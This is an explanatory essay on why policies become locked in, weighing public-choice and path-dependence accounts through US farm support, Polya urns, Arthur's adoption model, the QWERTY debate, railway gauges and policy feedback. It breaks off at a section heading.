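# Path dependence and public choice as explanations of policy lock-in

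## Policies that outlast their reasons

Policy lock-in occurs when a policy stays in force because a government adopted it earlier, even though the same government would not introduce it today. Public choice, a branch of economics, attributes lock-in to organised groups that profit from a policy and defend it. Historical institutionalism, a school of political science, attributes it to the investments and expectations that people build around a policy, which make it harder to abandon. These explanations overlap a good deal, but they can imply different ways of removing a policy, which matters to anyone writing rules for a field that changes as quickly as artificial intelligence.

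Farm support in the United States is a common example. In 1933, with farm incomes in collapse, Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which paid farmers to produce less so that prices would rise. Support for crop farmers has continued in one form or another ever since. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) uses it as its first example of a policy that outlived its purpose. Congress meant the programmes for impoverished farmers, but they continued after the recipients had become far wealthier than the taxpayers who funded them.

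Wealth figures still fit that description. The US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Economic Research Service puts the median wealth of family-farm households at $1.4 million, against $200,662 for all US households. The payments have not tapered off either. *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* (Good, 2026) reports the USDA's 2 December 2026 forecast that direct payments will total $43.6 billion for the year, up 51.1% after inflation, while farm income falls but stays above its 2006–2025 average. Total support is larger, because the definition of direct payments in the Economic Research Service's *Farm Sector Income & Finances* excludes government loans and crop-insurance payouts.

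The evidence on income is more mixed than the evidence on wealth. The median farm household had an income of $102,748 in 2024, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. But in 2023, 42% of family-farm households earned less than the US median of $80,610, according to department figures reprinted in Western Livestock Journal's *42% of family farms had income below US median* (2025). The share ranged from 73% on farms with low sales to 10% on very large ones. Part of the original reason therefore still holds for some farms, but crop payments largely follow output, so farms with low sales get the least.

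### A test for lock-in

A policy can outlast its rationale without being locked in. Farm support is usually attributed to a strong farm lobby, an explanation Coate and Morris consider seriously incomplete. A lobby strong enough to keep a subsidy should also be strong enough to win a new one. If so, farmers would have subsidies today whatever Congress did in 1933, and its decision that year does not explain why they have them now.

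Coate and Morris therefore use a stricter condition. A policy persists, in their sense, when it is in force later if and only if the government introduced it earlier. Write *p*₁ = 1 if the government introduces the policy in the first period and *p*₁ = 0 if it does not, and let *p*₂ record in the same way whether the policy is in force in the second. Lock-in requires two things at once:

- if *p*₁ = 1, then *p*₂ = 1;
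- if *p*₁ = 0, then *p*₂ = 0.

In the case of farm support, the first line is easy to observe, but the second is hard to establish because it describes a history that did not happen. If the lobby's strength is constant, *p*₂ = 1 on both lines, and the policy persists without lock-in.

"Absent" here means that the government never adopted the policy, so nobody ever arranged a farm or a career around it. A policy that Congress has just abolished does not count as absent, because the farmers who had planned on the payments would still be there and might well get them back within the year. Such a quick restoration is compatible with lock-in and may even be a symptom of it.

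Nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy, so the evidence has to come from comparisons, and farm support allows a rough one. The programmes of the 1930s came to cover mainly grains, cotton, tobacco, peanuts, dairy, wool and sugar, and most producers of meat, fruit and vegetables have had relatively little support since. Cattle ranchers and fruit growers have lobbies too, so the gap is some evidence that early adoption made a difference. The evidence is weak, though, because a scheme that works through loans and stockpiles would have favoured crops that store well, such as wheat, over perishable ones, such as lettuce, in any decade.

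### Cases that resemble lock-in

Some old policies last because people still want them. Any legislature would pass laws against burglary again today, for example. A fair amount of US farm support may also belong in this class. In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law whose farm provisions, excluding food aid, add a net $66 billion to spending over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Farm Bill After FY2025 Budget Reconciliation* (2025). Legislators do not usually expand a policy they are merely stuck with. Farmers also make a case for support as insurance, which would hold for rich farmers as well as poor ones. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer, told Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, that federal assistance guarantees some money when drought or flood strikes.

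However, the policy may have produced the present demand for it. People who bought land or machinery because they expected payments stand to lose more from repeal than they would have gained from a new programme. A vote in 2025, after nine decades of farm support, therefore does not show what Congress would want had there been none.

Neglect is harder to separate from lock-in, because a forgotten statute can also meet the counterfactual test of being in force although nobody would pass it now. But a locked-in policy survives attempts to repeal it, whereas one determined legislator can get a forgotten rule repealed in a session, because it has no defenders and little depends on it. Farm support is not a forgotten policy, since Congress returns to it about every five years in the farm bill, a single large law that covers crop programmes, food aid, conservation and much else.

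In other cases only the text of a policy survives. Two American statutes of 1938 and 1949, which farm lawyers call "permanent law", contain provisions requiring the government to support crop and dairy prices by reference to parity, the price that would give a commodity the purchasing power it had in 1910–1914. Every farm bill since the 1960s has suspended these provisions, so they are not in force and do not meet the first condition for lock-in.

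The permanent price supports could return to force without a vote in their favour. The current suspension runs out with the 2026 crop year, and unless Congress acts, permanent law begins to apply on 1 January 2027, starting with milk. The Congressional Research Service calculated the effect at July 2025 prices. The lowest permitted support price for milk was $52.35 per hundredweight and the market price was $20.80, so the government would have had to buy milk until the price rose to about two and a half times its market level. The estimated cost to the government is about $17 billion for one year, against a projected $10 million for dairy under the 2018 farm bill. It is hard to imagine Congress enacting such a scheme from scratch, so its return would be an unusually clear case of lock-in, though probably only for the weeks Congress took to suspend it again.

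### Two schools of explanation

Public choice applies economic reasoning to politics. It assumes that voters, officials and interest groups pursue their own ends, much as buyers and sellers do, and it examines who gains from a policy and what each side would spend to keep or end it. It starts from the problem of collective action, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. People who share an interest often fail to act on it, because acting takes individual effort while the whole group shares the result. Farm payments of $43.6 billion illustrate why farmers organise and taxpayers do not. The total comes to about $130 for each of some 340 million residents, too little to repay a trip to Washington. It averages about $23,000 for each of roughly 1.9 million farms, and the average is higher among farms that receive payments, since many receive nothing.

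The organised group often defends a rent, meaning income above what the owner's resources would earn in open competition, here because a rule limits competition. Pork illustrates this better than a cash subsidy, which is a plainer kind of transfer. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped cages, wherever the pigs were raised, and Maxwell told Moynihan that he gets about 5% more for hogs he sells there than for hogs he sells elsewhere. Part of that premium presumably covers the cost of roomier housing. Any remainder is a rent, because the ban keeps cheaper pork out of the market. As public-choice economists would expect, Maxwell co-founded a group that opposes a provision in the House's 2026 farm bill to cancel the ban.

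Historical institutionalists study how the order of events and existing institutions shape people's later choices. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, collects the school's main claims: timing matters, small or accidental events can have large consequences, and a course of action, once begun, can be almost impossible to reverse. Scholars often call all of this path dependence, and some mean only that the past affects the present, which few would dispute. Pierson reserves the term for a narrower process, in which each step along a course makes that course harder to leave. This happens through increasing returns, meaning that the benefit of an option, relative to its alternatives, grows as people use it more or for longer.

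A farmer might buy a combine harvester and grain bins because the government supports corn. The switching cost, meaning the new money and effort that another crop would require, gives the farmer a reason to keep growing corn. The price of the equipment is a sunk cost, which the farmer cannot recover and which is not by itself a reason to continue. As neighbours make the same choice, the local elevator, bank and seed dealer come to specialise in corn, which raises the switching cost for everyone even if nobody lobbies or earns a rent.

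In real cases, the two explanations usually overlap. A hog farmer who had rebuilt barns to meet California's standard would have both a premium to protect and an investment to lose. Either would be reason enough to oppose a repeal, so an observer couldn't tell from the opposition alone which one was behind it.

### Veto points

Both schools also rely on veto points, which are stages at which a person or body can stop a change in the law. The United States has many of them, and the farm bill of 2026 has run into several. The House passed its version on 30 April. A Senate committee voted the bill down in August (Roll Call, *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing*, 2026) and approved a version only in September, on party lines. The full Senate needs 60 votes out of 100 to pass it. Lawmakers were still at odds over food aid and livestock rules on 4 December (Wyant,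 *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0*, 2026).

Veto points can produce lock-in without rents or switching costs. Suppose a law needs 60 senators to pass and 60 to repeal. If between 41 and 59 senators favour it, they cannot pass it and their opponents cannot repeal it, so it is in force only if an earlier Senate adopted it. This happens because changing a policy takes agreement and keeping it does not, an asymmetry that Coate and Morris note in other economists' work. Veto points cannot explain why support for a law falls within that range, or why it might rise after adoption, which requires looking at the beneficiaries or the switching costs.

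The number of veto points also varies with the procedure. The budget law of 2025 passed the Senate under rules that required fewer than 60 votes, and the Congressional Research Service observes that this let Congress enact changes that might have been too contentious for an ordinary farm bill. When a policy has an expiry date, agreement is needed to keep it rather than to change it. Many farm programmes have such dates, but when those for the main crops and milk expire, permanent law brings back the price supports of 1949. A faction that blocks the farm bill for long enough therefore gets those supports instead of a free market. The Service's analysts list avoiding that outcome among the motives for passing farm bills, so regular renewal is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks.

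### What counts as a reversal

Full repeal takes a rule off the books. The pork provision in the House bill would come close to that, since Congress would cancel what California adopted. Amendment keeps the policy but changes its terms, as the 2025 budget law did when it moved part of the cost of food aid onto the states. Delay changes only the date the terms take effect. Senate Democrats want to delay that cost shift. Moynihan reports that the committee's Republican chairman offers one year, while its senior Democrat says the states need at least two.

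Replacement puts a different policy in place of the old one. In 1996 Congress replaced payments that varied with crop prices with fixed ones, and Lotterman (1996), in *Farm Bills and Farmers*, wrote that President Clinton had "almost" closed the chapter that Franklin Roosevelt opened in 1933. The "almost" proved right, because crop prices fell two years later and Congress topped up the payments. Finally, under non-enforcement, the policy remains law but officials stop applying it. The suspension of permanent law has the same practical effect, but Congress ordered it openly.

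If only repeals count as reversals, the 1949 act has survived for 77 years, although Congress has suspended its price supports for most of that time. Counting every amendment would mean that Congress overturns farm policy twice a decade. Reversals also differ in how easily they can be undone, because a delay or suspension expires on its own, while a repealed law has to pass every veto point again before it can return.

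A policy that passes the counterfactual test may be held in place by the groups that collect its rents or by the cost of switching to an alternative, and the mechanism affects how a government can remove it. If rents are the obstacle, reformers have to outvote the beneficiaries or buy them out. If switching costs are the obstacle, it may be enough to pay for the transition or wait until the old equipment wears out, even if the balance of political power has not changed.

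## Increasing returns and path dependence

Political scientists took much of the theory of path dependence from economists, who had developed it to explain why one technology beats another. The puzzle goes back to the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, who saw that when several firms can each cut their costs by growing, one of them will end up with the whole market, but could not work out which. It depended, he wrote, on "whichever firm first gets a good start" (quoted in Arthur, 1983, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*). Explaining how a good start becomes a permanent lead requires some probability theory.

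### The Polya urn

A Polya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each ball drawn at random goes back in with another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red would raise that chance to 3/4, and a black would bring it back to 1/2.

Three reds in a row have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Two reds and a black can come up in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, so they also have a probability of 1/4. The same goes for one red and two blacks, and for three blacks. With a fair coin, by contrast, three heads would have a probability of only 1/8. In general, after *n* draws, every number of reds from 0 to *n* is equally likely, so a run is as likely to end with 5% red balls as with 50%.

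Early draws matter most because the urn holds few balls. If the first draw is red, the share of red rises from 50% to 67%, and red has a 75% chance of being in the majority in the long run. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red raises the share by only half a percentage point, and red's chance of a long-run majority rises to only 54%. The share settles down as the urn fills because each new ball is a smaller part of the total, but it has no tendency to return to one half. When two of three balls are red, for example, the next draw takes the share to 3/4 or 1/2, and the average of those results, weighted by their chances, is exactly 2/3.

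Pierson uses the urn to argue that the sequence of events is crucial, but Page (2005) points out in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* that, strictly speaking, it isn't crucial here. Three reds followed by a black and a black followed by three reds each have a probability of 1/20, and both leave the same balls in the urn. An early draw has more influence because it changes the odds on all the later ones, but for someone who knows the urn's current contents, the order of past draws doesn't help predict later ones.

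### Two technologies, two kinds of adopter

A Polya urn almost always ends with a mixture of colours, whereas competing technologies often end with a single winner. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explains the difference with a model in which people choose for themselves. They arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must adopt technology A or technology B at once. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, but both technologies improve with use. Write *a* and *b* for the numbers of people who have already adopted each. The payoffs might then be:

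| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Leans towards B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first everyone follows their own taste. Somebody who leans towards B will choose A only if 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, which requires A to be more than 20 adopters ahead. Once A leads by 21, both kinds of people choose it from then on, and its lead grows with every arrival. The critical lead is the strength of the preference (2) divided by the gain from each extra adopter (0.1). If each adopter added twice as much, a lead of 11 would be enough.

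Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. The lead will eventually reach any limit, so one technology is certain to win. With these payoffs, this takes 441 adopters on average. A random lead of 10 gives A a 74% chance of taking the whole market, even though everyone so far has chosen according to their own taste.

In Arthur's account, small accidents decide which technology wins only under increasing returns. If use does not improve a technology, people keep to their own preferences, the accidents of who arrived first average out, and each technology ends up with about half the market. If use instead makes a technology more expensive, as with hydroelectric power once engineers have dammed the best sites, latecomers move to the less crowded option and the market again divides.

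### Where increasing returns come from

Rising payoffs are an assumption of the model. Pierson reports that Arthur traced increasing returns in real technologies to large set-up costs, learning effects, coordination effects and adaptive expectations. Any of these can fade, and they fade for different reasons.

Large set-up costs give people a reason to stick with one option. A factory that cost $1 million adds $100 to the cost of each unit if it makes 10,000 of them, but only $10 if it makes 100,000. That advantage lasts about as long as the building and machinery. When the owner has to replace them anyway, a new design can compete with the old one on more equal terms.

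Learning effects come from practice. Puffert's *Path Dependence* cites Robin Cowan's work on the light-water reactor, which engineers adapted from submarines. Governments rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses. Experience then made it the sensible choice for the next reactor, although Cowan argued that other designs might have been better with as much development. Learning stops protecting the leading technology when there is little left to learn. If both technologies in the model stopped improving after 15 adopters, people who lean towards B would never get more than 9.5 from A and would always get at least 10 from B, so the two would share the market indefinitely.

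Coordination effects occur when an option works better because other people use it too. Some farmers control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals. This is often impossible if the neighbours spray, because the chemicals drift, so a farmer may have to persuade the whole district to change. Puffert notes that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken such local standards. In other markets, an adapter that lets users of different systems work together could have the same effect.

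Adaptive expectations arise when people act on a forecast of what others will do, and their actions help make the forecast true. Manufacturers and distributors moved to the VHS video format rather than Betamax partly because they saw others doing so and expected VHS to win. Expectations can reverse much faster than a factory wears out. If a large producer convinces other firms that it is about to switch to a rival, those that want to be with the majority start to abandon the leader.

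### Four properties of the process

Arthur's model has four properties that have since become the standard description of increasing returns. One is unpredictability. An observer who knows every payoff can foresee that one technology will take the market, but not which one. Another is inflexibility, which increases as one technology gains a lead. If a government wants to rescue technology B when A is 30 adopters ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per person will bring back those who lean towards B. If it waits until A is 100 ahead, it will have to pay more than 8 per person to attract even these adopters, and more than 12 to attract everybody.

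Small events also have lasting effects. Ten extra people who lean towards A, arriving early, would barely change the final shares under constant returns, but under increasing returns they may decide which option wins. Mathematicians call such a process non-ergodic, meaning that the effects of early events do not fade over time.

The last property is possible inefficiency, which Arthur illustrates with different payoffs. Everybody now has the same tastes. A gives its first adopter 10, and 0.1 more for each person who has already chosen it, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3 per person. The first arrival chooses A, which makes A even more attractive to the next, and nobody tries B. Yet if everyone had chosen B, the thirty-first adopter would have received as much as the thirty-first adopter of A. Although each person makes the best choice available at the time, a group of 100 gets 1,495 in total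 from A and would have got 1,885 from B.

### The QWERTY dispute

The debate over whether real markets make mistakes of this kind became a long argument about typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the standard keyboard to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent in 1867. The metal arms of his machine jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming. The firearms maker Remington began production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned little more than 5,000 machines with the new layout. Rival inventors soon had designs that avoided jamming altogether, and some sold them with a more sensible keyboard. By the mid-1890s, however, the industry was converging on QWERTY.

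David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers switched to that layout because rearranging a machine's keys cost much less than retraining a typist. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely" to "the wrong system". The main evidence that the system was wrong came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

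Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that they had found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6%. Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. The size of the advantage affects whether retraining is worthwhile. If retraining takes a full-time typist four weeks of work, a 40% increase in speed, as some advertisers promised, would recover that time in ten weeks, but a 5% increase would take 80 weeks. Most people who use a keyboard today do not type all day, so they would need even longer.

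Liebowitz and Margolis have the better case on whether typists should switch now. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard to the Dvorak layout, and most modern computers offer the layout in their settings. A shortage of Dvorak machines therefore no longer explains why so few people use it. More likely, the gain is too small to justify relearning.

Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism of David's account of how QWERTY won is weaker. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they offered no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. It remains plausible that QWERTY owes its position to the early typing teachers, even if the world lost little as a result.

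### Errors that someone could have corrected

In 1995 the critics turned from typewriters to the theory. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that writers on path dependence had run together three different claims, which they call degrees:

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice is costly to leave, but it is as good as any other.
- Second-degree path dependence: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when it was made.
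- Third-degree path dependence: people knew enough to do better, and had a feasible way to do it, but still took or kept the worse option.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree cases as inefficient, because only these are remediable. A case is remediable only if the benefits of an alternative outweigh the expense and effort of adopting it, including the effort of getting everyone to change together. They think such cases are rare, since anyone who spots a remediable error can make money by correcting it.

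In Arthur's example of inefficiency, an owner of technology B who understood the payoffs could offer the first adopter 6 to choose it, the next 5.7, and so on down. After 20 adopters, B would need no further subsidy. The owner would have spent 63 to create a gain of 390 for a group of 100, and could recover the money by charging later adopters. The history of video recorders fits this argument fairly well. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but the backers of VHS promoted a format with longer tapes and overtook it within months.

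The argument requires a standard to have an owner with foresight. Many standards have no owner, and Puffert observes that most of the cases in the literature involve people who could not have known how a technology would develop. Pierson adds that nobody can patent a political institution. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves limit their negative conclusion to private markets and concede that less is known about other settings.

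Britain's coal wagons are a difficult case for sceptics of path dependence. Well into the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, most of which they did not own. Research by Peter Scott, which Puffert summarises, suggests that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and nineteenth-century regulations required them to carry the wagons or compensate the owners. The old wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

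Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the regulations sooner, so it is unclear whether the error was remediable. This omission points to a weakness in applying the test to policy. If the effort of overcoming political resistance counts as a cost like any other, a bad rule can pass as efficient simply because its defenders are determined.

### Increasing returns without path dependence

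David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, argues that critics of path dependence overemphasized inefficiency. He defines a process as path dependent when its long-run outcome depends on its own history, whether that outcome is good or bad. Page starts from a similar definition and concludes that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, which is awkward for much of the literature.

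Suppose an urn holds one red ball and two black balls. Drawing red adds one ball of each colour, which raises the share of red from 1/3 to 2/5. Drawing black adds two black balls in the first round, four in the second, six in the third, and so on. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, so both have increasing returns. But the returns to black are so much stronger that the urn becomes almost entirely black whatever the early draws are.

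For the opposite case, Page uses an urn that starts with one ball of each of four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, while green and brown are paired in the same way. After a red draw, the chance of drawing red again falls from 1/4 to 1/5, so no colour has increasing returns. But the chance of drawing either red or maroon rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and as a pair they behave like one colour in a Polya urn. Institutions that support one another could produce the same result, even if none of them gains from its own growth.

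Page also stresses exclusion, arguing that early sales decide which keyboard prevails only if owning one makes the other less worth having. Even if people value a keyboard more when others own one, they all eventually buy both keyboards if they are happy to own two, whichever went on sale first. Limited budgets create the same conflict between public projects, because money spent on a prison is not available for a university.

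The early car industry shows how hard it is to apply these distinctions. Steam, electric and petrol cars all became cheaper and better as more people bought them. Page thinks petrol would have won in any rerun of history because its returns increased fastest. Arthur thinks petrol may have won because a couple of temporarily superior models appeared between 1896 and 1898, and he cites engineering work suggesting that steam might have been better with equal development. Both accept that returns were increasing, but they disagree about whether steam could have won, and sales figures for petrol cars are not enough to settle this.

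Persistence from one year to the next is weak evidence too. Suppose a law has a 5% chance of repeal in any year when it is in force, and a 5% chance of adoption in any year when it is not. After ten years, the probability that it is in force is 67% if the legislature passed it at the start and 33% if it did not, but after 50 years the gap is only half a percentage point. The Ergodic Theorem, which Page thinks historians neglect, generalises this result. If a process moves among a limited number of states with fixed probabilities, and can get from any state to any other, its long-run pattern does not depend on where it began. For the original decision to matter permanently, something has to change with time. For example, rising switching costs might make repeal less likely the longer the law has been in force.

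### What an observer must show

Evidence that an outcome is old, or that its users benefit when others use it too, is not enough to call it path dependent. An observer also has to show that a different outcome was possible at the start, that something other than the winner's lasting merits decided between them, and that leaving became more costly as people built on the choice. The observer does not have to prove that the outcome is inefficient, but anyone who claims it is a mistake should say who could have corrected it and at what cost.

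Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, comes close to meeting this standard. More than half the world's track has a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because George Stephenson, the English engineer, had worked on a coal tramway that used it. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others, had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Other outcomes were clearly possible, since Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges. Technical merit doesn't explain the result very well either, because engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge.

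There is also evidence that switching gauges became more expensive. Builders nearly always gave new lines the same gauge as the lines they joined, and replacement track had to fit the existing trains, so the gauge stayed in use after all the original equipment was gone. Puffert finds that railways removed many of the most wasteful mismatches fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Mismatches lasted where a non-standard network had become large before anyone saw the value of converting it. Spain is one such place, and the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has so far kept it from changing.

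## How policies strengthen or weaken their own support

A railway gauge is hard to change because track and trains have to match. In 1990 the economist Douglass North argued that institutions also have increasing returns, because people fit their plans to the law and to one another's plans. He wanted to explain why poor countries don't simply copy the institutions of rich ones. Income gaps between countries have often lasted for generations, although standard theory implied that poor countries would copy rich ones and that incomes would converge fairly quickly.

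North's *Institutional Change* defines institutions as the rules that people impose on their dealings with one another, including written laws, unwritten norms and the enforcement of both. Firms, parties and agencies work within these rules and learn the skills that the rules reward. If piracy pays best, they will invest in becoming better pirates. A government that later wants to encourage trade will find that its most capable organisations have little experience of it.

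Pierson reports that North applied all four of Arthur's sources of increasing returns to institutions, and stressed how institutions fit together. For example, a contract is worth more where courts enforce it, and a bank lends more readily where it can rely on both. Replacing one part may therefore lose some of the benefit of the others, so North expects most change to be gradual and to happen where the people affected are least able to resist.

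North's main example is American land policy. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787 set rules for land ownership and statehood in the territory north of the Ohio River, and it banned slavery there. Because of the ban, a large proportion of settlers came from New England. They were more literate and less likely to be tenants than settlers elsewhere, and they helped bring about early investment in public schools. As territories became states, their representatives in turn changed the land laws. Squatters won first claim to the land they occupied, and Congress eventually gave land away under the Homestead Act. South of the river, where slavery was legal, public policy developed quite differently. The contrast suggests that a law can shape the electorate that votes on later laws, although the two regions also differed in climate and crops.

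North also notes that organisations formed under a set of rules usually have a stake in keeping them. This resembles the public-choice explanation, and North counts it among the causes of path dependence. Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, likewise finds more common ground between historical and rational-choice scholars than either side usually assumes.

### From institutions to laws

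North's examples were mostly basic rules about property and government. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, extended the argument to ordinary legislation, arguing that a subsidy or a pension law also sets rules and rewards. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the effect of an existing policy on the resources, interests and beliefs that shape later politics.

Farm support is one of Pierson's examples. According to research by Margaret Weir and Theda Skocpol, US programmes of the 1930s brought together large cotton producers in the South and better-off corn and wheat farmers in the Midwest. The American Farm Bureau Federation represented this alliance and became very influential in Congress. Sweden's Social Democrats supported farm prices in the same decade without limiting production, which appealed to small farmers and helped ally them with industrial workers.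 Both governments wanted to raise farm incomes, but their methods helped produce different coalitions.

The result of the counterfactual test for lock-in depends partly on whether a policy built its own support. The farm lobby's present strength is part of the lock-in if the early programmes built the lobby, but it counts against lock-in if the lobby would have been powerful whatever Congress did in 1933. The Farm Bureau already existed in 1933, so the programmes can at most have strengthened it and changed its membership.

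Other policies have given people a reason to join organisations. In Sweden, trade unions administered unemployment insurance, which encouraged workers to become members. Bo Rothstein compared several countries and found that union membership rose rapidly and settled at a higher level where governments had unions run the insurance. In the United States, gaps in public health cover for the elderly created a market for insurance from the American Association of Retired Persons. The insurance attracted members, and the association became a formidable lobby.

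Feedback can also work through households that never join an organization. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policies encouraged people to buy homes in the suburbs and drive to work. Millions of these separate decisions then limited what later governments could do about energy use or school segregation. Pierson points out that this kind of lock-in is easy to overlook because it often produces no conflict. Once an alternative has become implausible, nobody campaigns for it. To detect the effect, an observer needs to make a comparison with a similar place where people did not make the same commitments.

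### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

Pierson's article of 2000 goes further and argues that increasing returns should be especially common in politics, for four reasons.

Collective action is important in politics. An employee with an annoying boss can look for another job without waiting for colleagues, but there is little point in working for a new political party unless many others do too, and coming second often wins nothing. People therefore try to guess which organisation others will back, and established ones have the advantage of already being set up.

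Skocpol's research on US voluntary associations gives some idea of how long organisations can last. Of 40 large associations founded before 1900, 19 kept more than 1% of the population as members for at least five decades, and ten were still above that level at the end of the twentieth century. Skocpol halved the threshold for groups that admitted only men or only women. The figures are weaker evidence for increasing returns than Pierson suggests, because three-quarters of the 40 had fallen below the threshold by the end of the century, and Skocpol left out the many associations that never reached it.

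Politics also has many institutions whose rules are binding. A customer who dislikes a shop can go elsewhere, but a law binds even the people who dislike it. People have to adapt to the law, perhaps by learning a skill or signing a long contract, and each adaptation makes the current law more useful to them than a hypothetical alternative. Lawmakers then write other laws that assume these adaptations.

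The third reason is that people who hold authority can use it to gain more. A party that wins a narrow majority might redraw the electoral districts to make its next victory easier. Pierson treats this as distinct from the sources that Arthur and North described. If this continues long enough, opponents may stop fighting because they expect to lose, and the imbalance of power becomes harder to see. Critics have replied that nobody can test this claim systematically, since silence might also mean that people are content.

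Finally, political results are hard to interpret. A company can see that its profits are falling, but if poverty rises during an anti-poverty programme, the government cannot easily tell whether the programme failed or a recession outweighed its benefits. People tend to accept evidence that fits their existing view and discount the rest. Pierson concludes that beliefs about politics are path dependent, because they take effort to form and are more useful when others share them.

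### Why mistakes are slow to correct

Liebowitz and Margolis emphasised that markets have some protection against lasting errors, but Pierson thinks the equivalent protections in politics are weak. Competition rarely removes a public body, because a badly run pension ministry has no rival to take over its customers. North argues in *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time* that organisations with few competitors have less incentive to acquire new knowledge, so the institutions around them tend to stay as they are. Learning from mistakes does little to make up for the lack of competition when officials cannot agree on what went wrong.

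Politicians also have short time horizons. The drawbacks of changing a policy usually appear within a few years, while the benefits may go to a later government. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010, meaning the finances of Social Security, the US public pension system. But politicians do sometimes act on distant problems. Two years later, when the pension fund had nearly run out, Congress raised the retirement age for people who would not turn 62 until 2000 or later.

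Many political institutions also favour the status quo, sometimes by design. The political scientist Terry Moe argues that politicians who expect their rivals to win office later may create agencies that are hard for anyone to control, including their own side. Governments may also want to bind themselves. If a monarch lets parliament control taxation, for example, merchants have less reason to fear for their property and more reason to invest. Rules that prevent useful reforms can therefore have benefits that a count of failed reforms would leave out.

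Pierson acknowledges in a footnote that governments have one advantage over markets because they can order everyone to change at once. Britain's move to metric measurement would have been difficult or impossible if every shop and factory had waited for the others. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in 1967. Pierson treats the metric system as a modest exception because the cost to each user was fairly low and the main problem was coordination. But coordination is also one of the main sources of increasing returns, so the exception may cover many technical standards. A government order helps less where each person would face a large cost even if everyone changed together.

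### What "sunk costs" leaves out

In 1993 Pierson wrote that people's adaptations to a policy generate "sunk costs". By 2000 he considered this common term unfortunate, because to economists a sunk cost is irrelevant to present choices. In path dependence the past matters because earlier adaptations still provide benefits and an alternative may need a large new investment before it can do better.

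Suppose a state's computer system provides services worth $30 million a year. A newer system would provide services worth $33 million a year but cost $45 million to install. Switching would gain the state $3 million a year and take 15 years to pay for itself, even before interest. The amount the state originally spent on the old system, whether $6 million or $600 million, makes no difference. If the old system breaks down and a replacement of the same type would also cost $45 million, the new one immediately becomes the better choice.

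Now suppose that the old system still works and that staff have learned to use it so well that its services are worth $35 million a year. The state should keep it even if somebody offers to install the new one free. What staff have learned matters to this decision, although the original price is still irrelevant. The benefits of such learning can also outlast the original equipment, as the long life of railway gauges shows.

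Reformers should respond differently to sunk costs and switching costs. Someone who says that the government has spent too much on a programme to stop now is making a mistake in reasoning, and pointing this out may help. A user who would need to buy new equipment and retrain staff has a valid concern, and may need money or time to make the change.

Michigan's automated system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims, MiDAS, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, found that a single administrative decision was enough to start the system, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev uses Pierson's theory to explain the difference. Such systems produce figures on money saved and violations detected, which help officials justify budgets, and caseworkers cannot soften a rule written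 in computer code.

The slow reversal does not show that leaving MiDAS became harder over time, because the same lawsuits might have been just as hard to win in the system's first year. The settlement is also not a switching cost in the usual sense if it compensated people for harm the state had already done. Showing increasing returns would require evidence that the agency had reorganised its staff, budgets or other software around MiDAS, and that undoing this became harder each year.

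### Paying for two retirements

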